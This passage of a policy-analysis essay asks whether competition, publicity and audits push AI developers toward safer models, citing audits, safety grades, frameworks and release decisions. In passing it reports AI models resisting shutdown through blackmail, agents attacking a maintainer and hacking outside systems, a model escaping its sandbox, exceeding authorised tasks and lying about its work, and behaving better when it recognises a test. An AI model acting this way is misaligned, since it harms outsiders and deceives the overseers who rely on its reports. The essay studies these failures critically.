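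The public had not complained about this fault, and there was no sign that X was losing customers over it. X fixed it because Ofcom, which has legal powers, had looked into it, and Ofcom was looking only because of the Grok scandal. A visible failure can therefore help uncover hidden ones if the investigator can demand internal information and looks beyond the original complaint.

The public learned about Meta's rules because someone gave Reuters the document, and about the shortened tests of OpenAI's o3 because people involved talked to a newspaper. These leaks show that hidden failures exist, but they are no better than scandals for estimating their number, since they depend on who is willing to talk.

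To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would have to control which failures become public. They could test a range of models for the same faults, publish a random selection of the results, give the rest only to the developers, and repeat the tests a few months later. If developers fixed the published faults much more often, publicity would be the likely reason. If they fixed both kinds equally often, the fixes would mainly have come from learning about the faults. Researchers would have to exclude the most dangerous faults from the random selection, because publishing how to get a model's help with a biological weapon could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

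## Whether published tests and ratings change model behavior

The closest thing to such an experiment began in 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, on photographs of members of parliament with a range of skin tones. All three misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

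The researchers sent the results of this audit, called Gender Shades, to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies the following February. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon. The error gap in the table is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
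| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs. The audit therefore probably caused at least part of the improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues, who studied securities filings, cite the result as evidence that publicizing failures can push companies to reduce them.

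We can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups came from the audit, because nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017. Those two companies may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random, since they added Amazon after learning that police used its software.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the problem. The companies heard about it privately first, and IBM already had better results to show when the researchers presented the audit in February. IBM may have acted because it had learned of the fault, because it expected embarrassing headlines, or because it knew that two competitors had heard the same news.

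This hidden failure was also unusually easy to fix through market pressure. Many of the people the software misjudged weren't customers, but fixing the fault made the product more accurate for everyone who bought it. Training a model to refuse help with a dangerous virus doesn't improve the product for its buyers in this way.

A company's own figures could still mislead buyers. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

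### Automated audits of chatbots

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, does something similar for language models. A researcher describes a situation, such as a company's AI agent discovering fraud in the company's files. An AI "auditor" then plays the users and simulates the software around the model under test, changing its approach as the conversation goes on. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. For harmful behaviors like these, a lower score is better.

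Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models in 111 situations. Average scores for overall misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Kimi K2 were among the worst.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 test situations and newer models. It used judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which should reduce the risk that a judge favors its maker. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. Earlier models had much more often given answers that could help someone make dangerous drugs or plan a terrorist attack. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then lying about them.

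*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Petri's absolute scores change with the mix of situations, while comparisons between models remain informative. A score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 15% of real conversations, and the October and January scores shouldn't be plotted on one graph. Each set can still show whether newer models behave better than older ones in the same test.

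### A race toward alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. He points to falling misalignment scores at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google during 2025, and treats xAI as an exception.

Rinehart also borrows an argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops releasing models also stops learning how to make them safer.

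There is a good commercial reason to expect published tests and ratings to have some effect on model behavior. An insurer that lets an AI agent handle claims doesn't want the agent to lie about which claims it has checked. As companies give models longer tasks with less supervision, honesty becomes a larger part of what they are paying for.

But Rinehart's evidence shows only that scores fell while companies were competing, not that competition made them fall. His main source for the trend is *Alignment is not solved* by Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic. Leike instead credits simple changes to training and a useful way to measure progress. For example, Anthropic trained its models on material about situations in which earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, this kind of misbehavior fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests.

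Leike also recalls being nervous enough about the models of early 2025 to write an internal memo. Concern among staff could have led to the same training changes at a company with no close rivals. Competition may still have helped fund the research or led Anthropic to fix the problem sooner.

Publicity about Petri scores can't explain the early improvement. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, before it published the first scores, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5. xAI's record also weakens the argument that competition improves model behavior, because xAI competed for many of the same customers and its model still behaved worse.

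The improvements also included some that customers would not obviously pay for, such as refusing to help plan terrorist attacks. Fear of scandal, employees' values and the prospect of regulation all seem to explain these better than customer demand does.

### What happened to the scores in 2026

Anthropic's alignment scores improved overall in 2026, but with setbacks, even though competition was at least as intense as before. This suggests that competition does not reliably make models more aligned. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, released in June, to be roughly level with Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 became its best-scoring model so far, but Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in September. OpenAI also found, in coding tests, that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more readily than GPT-5.5 had.

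The details of the September result reveal more than the overall score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow standing instructions to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless. Businesses that build on a model usually write those instructions, and their users receive the falsehoods.

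The model got better at avoiding behavior that annoys paying customers and slightly worse at protecting other people, which is roughly the pattern that market discipline would produce. One release is weak evidence, though, and nothing in the system card suggests that Anthropic intended this trade-off.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mythos 5.1 had scored better on the audit than Mythos 5, so a customer who looked only at the audit score would have missed the increase in estimated risk.

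Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models often pursue *apparent* success at a task. If so, customers may reward this fault, because work that only looks finished can pass for good work until someone checks it.

Harm to outsiders hasn't disappeared either. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. In its own simulations that summer, Anthropic looked for serious misbehavior by agents, using models from six developers, and still found it.

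### When a model recognizes the test

A published score is useful to customers only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but models increasingly recognize tests. When Anthropic made Petri's situations more realistic, the rate at which Claude models showed signs of noticing the test fell by a median of 47%, a large improvement that still left about half the problem.

Leike thought that models' awareness of being tested accounted for only a small part of the progress in 2025. Anthropic had removed training data that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the final model was less suspicious and better behaved. This counts against the idea that the model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

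The evidence from late 2026 is more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that when Anthropic analyzed Mythos 5.2's internal workings, it linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic didn't report how the choices changed, so we don't know how much better the model looked as a result.

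In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), measured such a change directly in a small experiment. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

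Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as the next-best model on a set of similar traps, but it seemed no more honest on work that didn't look like a trap. These results came from a couple of days' work, and the author calls them tentative. If they hold up, a customer could choose the model with the best score and get no safer behavior in ordinary use.

So far, there is little sign that customers choose models by these scores. GPT-4o was among the worst performers on Petri in October 2025, two months after its users had protested to get it back. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored badly, yet Gemini was gaining users quickly. Most of those users had probably never heard of Petri, and Google's bundling may have mattered more to them.

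### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Factual guessing should be an easier case, because it harms the person who asked. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted they didn't know, which it calls the hallucination rate. It published these figures in late October and November 2026 for models running at high or maximum effort.

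| Model | Developer | Guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A buyer can easily misread these large differences. Suppose one model can correctly answer 900 questions out of 1,000 and guesses incorrectly on 59% of the rest, which gives 59 wrong answers. Another can correctly answer only 500 and guesses incorrectly on 11% of the rest, which gives 55 wrong answers. The first model has a far higher hallucination rate, but it makes about the same number of mistakes and answers 400 more questions correctly.

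A law firm might still prefer the second model, since an invented citation can do much more harm than an "I don't know", while someone with a casual trivia question would probably prefer the first. The published rate lets each of them choose, which they couldn't do by trying the models for an afternoon.

It is too early to say whether customers switched. Estimates of chatbot traffic run only to October, and the firm published most of this comparison at the end of that month or later. Even a shift toward Gemini would be hard to interpret, because Google released new models around the same time.

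Developers have mixed incentives about guessing. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing can raise a model's score and can't lower it. In Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy, which accounts for mistakes, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. These results came before the autumn comparison, so the change wasn't a response to it. But they show that a developer can measure guessing, publish the result and still release a model that guesses more.

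### Grades for whole companies

Few customers will read a 200-page system card. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to give them something simpler. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, with the stated aim of creating "reputational pressure".

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company has a safety framework and how it protects whistleblowers. They use public documents and an optional company survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averages their grades.

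The table's July 2026 and December 2025 grades both come from the July 2026 edition, which lists the earlier grades for comparison. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum and gives exact grades only for the best and worst companies.

| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
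| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these letter grades mean little. OpenAI, for example, scored 0.02 points below a C+, which starts at 2.3. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much harder to dismiss, even if a panel worried about advanced AI grades every company harshly.

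Several companies received better grades from the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 than in 2024, but the panel had partly changed and companies had other reasons to publish more about safety. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026 after improving its framework, but it could as easily have been responding to the law as to its poor grade.

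Public criticism doesn't seem to have led xAI to improve. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported bad marks for xAI and other companies in December 2025. Seven months later, xAI's grade had dropped to an F, and the institute listed no progress by the company.

The leading companies also resisted pressure where giving in would have been expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, yet Anthropic kept its C+ rating and first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the weakened promises as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

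Companies scored highest in the areas that are easiest to improve. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information, but no company got more than a D+ for preparing for existential risks. A company can raise its grade within weeks by publishing a document, but showing that it could control a much more capable model may take years and may not be possible.

Customers who take the index seriously also have few good options. Switching from OpenAI to Anthropic would mean moving from a company graded C to one graded C+, and the reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work too. The grades might be more useful to a government writing a purchasing contract, because it can ask for a particular safeguard instead of just choosing the best of nine companies with disappointing grades.

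### How a public score can mislead

Once a score affects sales, companies have a reason to improve it by whatever method is easiest. The clearest case involves Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models using votes from people who put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

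*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few favored companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted their own models and confirmed that the method raised scores, even with identical or nearly identical versions.

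Identical models can get different scores because different people vote on them. If a company tests ten models and reports only the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. The ranking method assumes a fair sample of results, and discarding the low scores violates that assumption.

Testing ten versions and releasing the best is sensible quality control, but it misleads customers if the company doesn't retest the winner or releases a different version. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 model with a second-place score on Chatbot Arena, but the score belonged to an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Chatbot Arena said that Meta should have been clearer, and it changed its own rules to make results fairer and easier to reproduce.

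A rule against swapping models doesn't stop people from voting for answers they like, so a developer can follow every rule of such a leaderboard and still climb it by flattering them. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness, and the update they influenced came out the same month.

Safety scores have a version of this problem too. Rinehart quotes Leike, who was enthusiastic about finally having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning one that researchers can improve step by step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested how far such improvements carry over to another measure. AI agents looked for training methods that did well on a safety score, and the researchers then checked some of those methods with Petri. For one kind of failure, going from a poor method to a middling one lowered the Petri score from 7.0 to 5.4, on a scale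 where lower is safer. The method that did best on the original safety score got 5.7 on Petri, no better than the middling one. With only four methods for each kind of failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

Test designers have responded since 2025. The third version of Petri, a testing tool, can run a model with the same instructions and software that customers use, which should make the test harder for the model to recognize and the tested product closer to the one on sale. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that rivals will trust its results, which no longer come from a competitor. Some developers now let outside assessors work inside the company, where they can examine more than a finished model and its published score.

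## Competitive pressure in safety policies and release decisions

Assessors inside a company can watch decisions that customers rarely see, such as whether a model has become dangerous and when it is ready for release. Most large developers publish a policy for these decisions, called a *safety framework*, that sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Comparing successive versions of these frameworks with the companies' actions gives some idea of how much rivals affect their choices.

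Many people in the field think that competition strongly affects AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The companies' policies and decisions are more direct evidence than these opinions, some of which come from the companies' own employees.

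### OpenAI's clause about competitors

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with a "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing danger. For a "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of danger, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI (2023) had called the first version, from December 18, 2023, a "living document". When it announced the second, OpenAI listed a new clause about competitors among the changes. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

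- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

An example shows how much depends on OpenAI's judgment of the overall risk. Suppose 100 people want help making a weapon, and each tries two chatbots. A rival's chatbot helps half of them, while OpenAI's refuses 99% of the time. If the two chatbots' refusals are unrelated, about 50 people get help. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that its chatbot refuses only 60% of the time, it is still more protective than the rival, but 70 people get help. The total would stay at 50 if OpenAI's chatbot helped only people the rival's chatbot also helped. The clause would allow the change in that case, but the overlap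 between two chatbots' failures is very hard to measure.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the clause that lets it lower its requirements because of a rival. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, but made no such promise about this routine judgment.

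Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The Decoder noted that the new version came shortly after the reports of OpenAI's shortened tests. However, Anthropic's policy had already contained a similar clause since October 2024.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change under the clause. In May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

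Competition doesn't explain every weaker rule. In the same 2025 update, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. It explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and did not mention what rivals were doing.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic committed to pausing development if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

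Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This makes some sense, because if a company that is behind stops, the leaders carry on and the danger hardly changes. But if three companies with this policy are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous their models are. Companies also can't see each other's unreleased models, so the leader may not know that it is leading.

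Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result could force a company to stop for months while its rivals keep building, the people interpreting it have a strong reason to find the model safe. A strict promise can therefore make the tests less reliable. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

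Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This explanation is fairly believable, because a company known for safety has little to gain from admitting that competition weakened its policy. But it also shifts some of the blame to rivals.

Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They expected the pressure to come from the investors and computing providers that pay for expensive training runs. If they are right, a developer's most influential funders push it to move faster, and customers would have to push harder to slow it down.

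Customers did not visibly push back against the revision, and there is no sign that Anthropic lost many users over the weaker promise to pause, which was in a long policy document. The revision came just before the Pentagon dispute brought Claude a surge of new users.

### Exceptions, late reports and narrow readings

A company can also keep a rule but interpret it loosely. OpenAI's shortened testing of o3 is the best-known sign of haste. Several other cases concern what a company tested or published before a release.

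In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model card, a document that summarizes a model's tests and limitations. Google described the early release as experimental, although anyone could use it. Until the card came out, customers couldn't check when or how well Google had tested the model, though the delay does not prove that the testing was late or poor.

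Gallagher describes a similar dispute over Google's "Deep Think" mode. On February 12, 2026, Google released a version that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said the mode ran on the older model and the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had carried out more evaluations, but it did not publish them at the time. A week after the release, it published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

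The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. The framework gives this reading some support, since OpenAI can show that a misaligned model is safe by showing that it can't act autonomously. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so it could hardly be confident that the model lacked that ability.

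xAI's case is easier to judge. In August 2025, it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

People involved in testing o3 blamed competition. Nobody in a position to know has publicly said the same about these other decisions. Each let a company release a model sooner than a stricter reading of its rules would have allowed. Competitive pressure could explain that, but so could poor organization or honest disagreement about vague wording.

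New laws give companies more reason to follow their published rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the risk of a penalty for breaking a promise also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with the law by publishing a separate, much thinner document and left its more detailed policy voluntary.

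OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, and kept its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 26 minutes when its revenue was approaching $20 billion a year.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accepted substantial delays despite strong competition. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks.

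OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models did during training and testing. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

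Ordinary customers had little to do with OpenAI's response to the hack. The known victims were outside organizations, and ChatGPT users could not see how OpenAI isolated its training systems. Legal exposure and fear of a worse accident are better explanations, since a company whose software breaks into another company's systems risks legal action. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to fix the problem, because its own research depended on keeping its models contained.

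Political pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's slowdown. OpenAI announced it just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. But OpenAI says it restricted its models' ability to run code immediately after the hack, apparently weeks before the announcement. The threat therefore doesn't seem to explain the first steps, though it could have encouraged OpenAI to do more or to publicize what it had done.

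The slowdown also had limits. By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks after saying it might have reached the Critical level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI was still promising an update and acknowledged that the original framework was obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

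### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two internal alignment tests, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within the task it was authorized to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

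*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to get around obstacles it was supposed to respect.

No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so none could have left because of it, but the reaction OpenAI expected from customers is a strong candidate for its reason. A business that lets an agent work on its files overnight would care a great deal if the agent opened the wrong files and lied about it. These faults would probably have become visible within weeks of the launch, and market discipline should be best at preventing failures that customers can see so soon.

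Reputational damage may also have had a delayed effect. OpenAI promised to block launches over deception after the backlash against its flattering GPT-4o update, so that backlash may have contributed to the rule that stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not publicly linked the two.

The timing is also consistent with government pressure. The news came out the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the White House was planning to vet advanced models before wide release. The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before frontier training continues. This timing would suit a company that wanted to seem responsible in Washington. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have planned to publicize the decision at all.

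A shortage of computing power is a less flattering explanation for the delay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan earlier in September. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue by delaying another model. The shortage alone would not explain why OpenAI cited two specific tests, but it could have made the decision to delay easier.

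OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than the headlines suggested. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI would accept a delay of a month or so over faults that its customers would have hated, but not how long it would wait if the danger fell only on people who weren't its customers and a rival was about to take the lead.

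OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders can count the releases, but they don't know when OpenAI would have launched them under the old requirements.

### Letting assessors inside

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within agreed limits and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

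These arrangements address hidden failures more directly than customers can. An assessor with inside access could find out that a company had shortened a test or ignored a bad result. METR also works with both companies, so it may learn which is more careful, although confidentiality could prevent it from disclosing this.

Regulation seems to explain the arrangements better than customer demand does. The White House accord of September 2026 provided for safety audits, and several states had passed or were considering laws on independent assessment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed a California bill on independent safety assessors and another on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported. A company that expects compulsory audits can, by starting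 early, gain experience and some influence over the eventual rules.

Business customers may still benefit from the reports, and both companies probably hope to look trustworthy. But a company that wanted only that could have hired a consultancy and kept control over publication. Giving up a veto is a more serious commitment, and it will be more convincing if an assessor publishes something embarrassing and keeps its access.

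### Racing to the top

Anthropic has long argued that one careful company can improve the others, an idea it calls a "race to the top". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that if one company adopts a good safety practice, others copy it because they don't want to look irresponsible and because researchers prefer to work for responsible companies. The first company then loses its advantage and has to find something else to improve.

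Amodei's example was interpretability, research into how models work internally. Anthropic invested in it early, and other companies later built up their own teams. The example is imperfect because Chris Olah, who led this work at Anthropic, had previously done similar research at Google and OpenAI. The pressure Amodei described came partly from employees and recruits, who know much more about a company's safety work than customers do.

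The table traces five practices, including one that made safety rules weaker.

| Practice | Early adopter | How it spread | Whether it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework with danger thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after three months, Google DeepMind after eight, nine companies by 2025 | The documents lasted |
| Promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic, September 2023 | Other leading developers made versions of it | Four companies had weakened or dropped it by July 2026 |
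| Clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival is careless | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI after six months | OpenAI does not appear to have used it |
| Extra safeguards against help with biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI after two months, then others | So far |
| Embedded outside assessors | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI after one month | Too early to tell |

Safety frameworks spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found danger thresholds in nine companies' policies and protections against the theft of model weights in eleven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

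But Anthropic's example was only one of several influences. METR had also proposed policies of this kind, and OpenAI credits that proposal in its framework. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Most of the nine companies published theirs only after developers promised governments to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Competition in responsibility might explain OpenAI's quick response, but the promise to governments better explains the later policies.

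The safeguards against biological weapons are stronger evidence that careful practices can spread. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added them in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. Competition did not quickly eliminate these safeguards, although they do little to win customers. Motives other than sales probably explain them, as with refusals to help plan terrorist attacks. The safeguards also interfere fairly little with business, since they affect a narrow range of requests and don't stop a company from releasing its model.

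The leading companies copied each other's frameworks and extra filters, which cost much less than a pause would. They dropped their promises to pause once pausing looked as though it might be expensive. Companies can also copy weaker rules. If Anthropic's example helped persuade others to publish frameworks, its later decision to weaken its own may have made it easier for them to do the same.

OpenAI's interest in coordinating with rivals in late 2026 suggests that it wasn't confident they would follow its slowdown unprompted. In September, Sam Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's public appeals that month. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg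 Brockman proposed shared safety standards but also praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice.

In August, Siegler's (2026) *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* noted that the industry seemed to be slowing without any formal agreement. By October, Altman was presenting employees with three proposals for pacing AI, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

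Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that an agreement to delay models could look like competitors restricting output, which American antitrust law is meant to prevent. Even if a court would eventually allow the agreement, the risk of an investigation may deter companies. Felstead suggests clearer guidance or a legal exemption for safety cooperation. Companies can already cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though this required much less of each company than jointly delaying a release would.

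### Reasons that outsiders can't check

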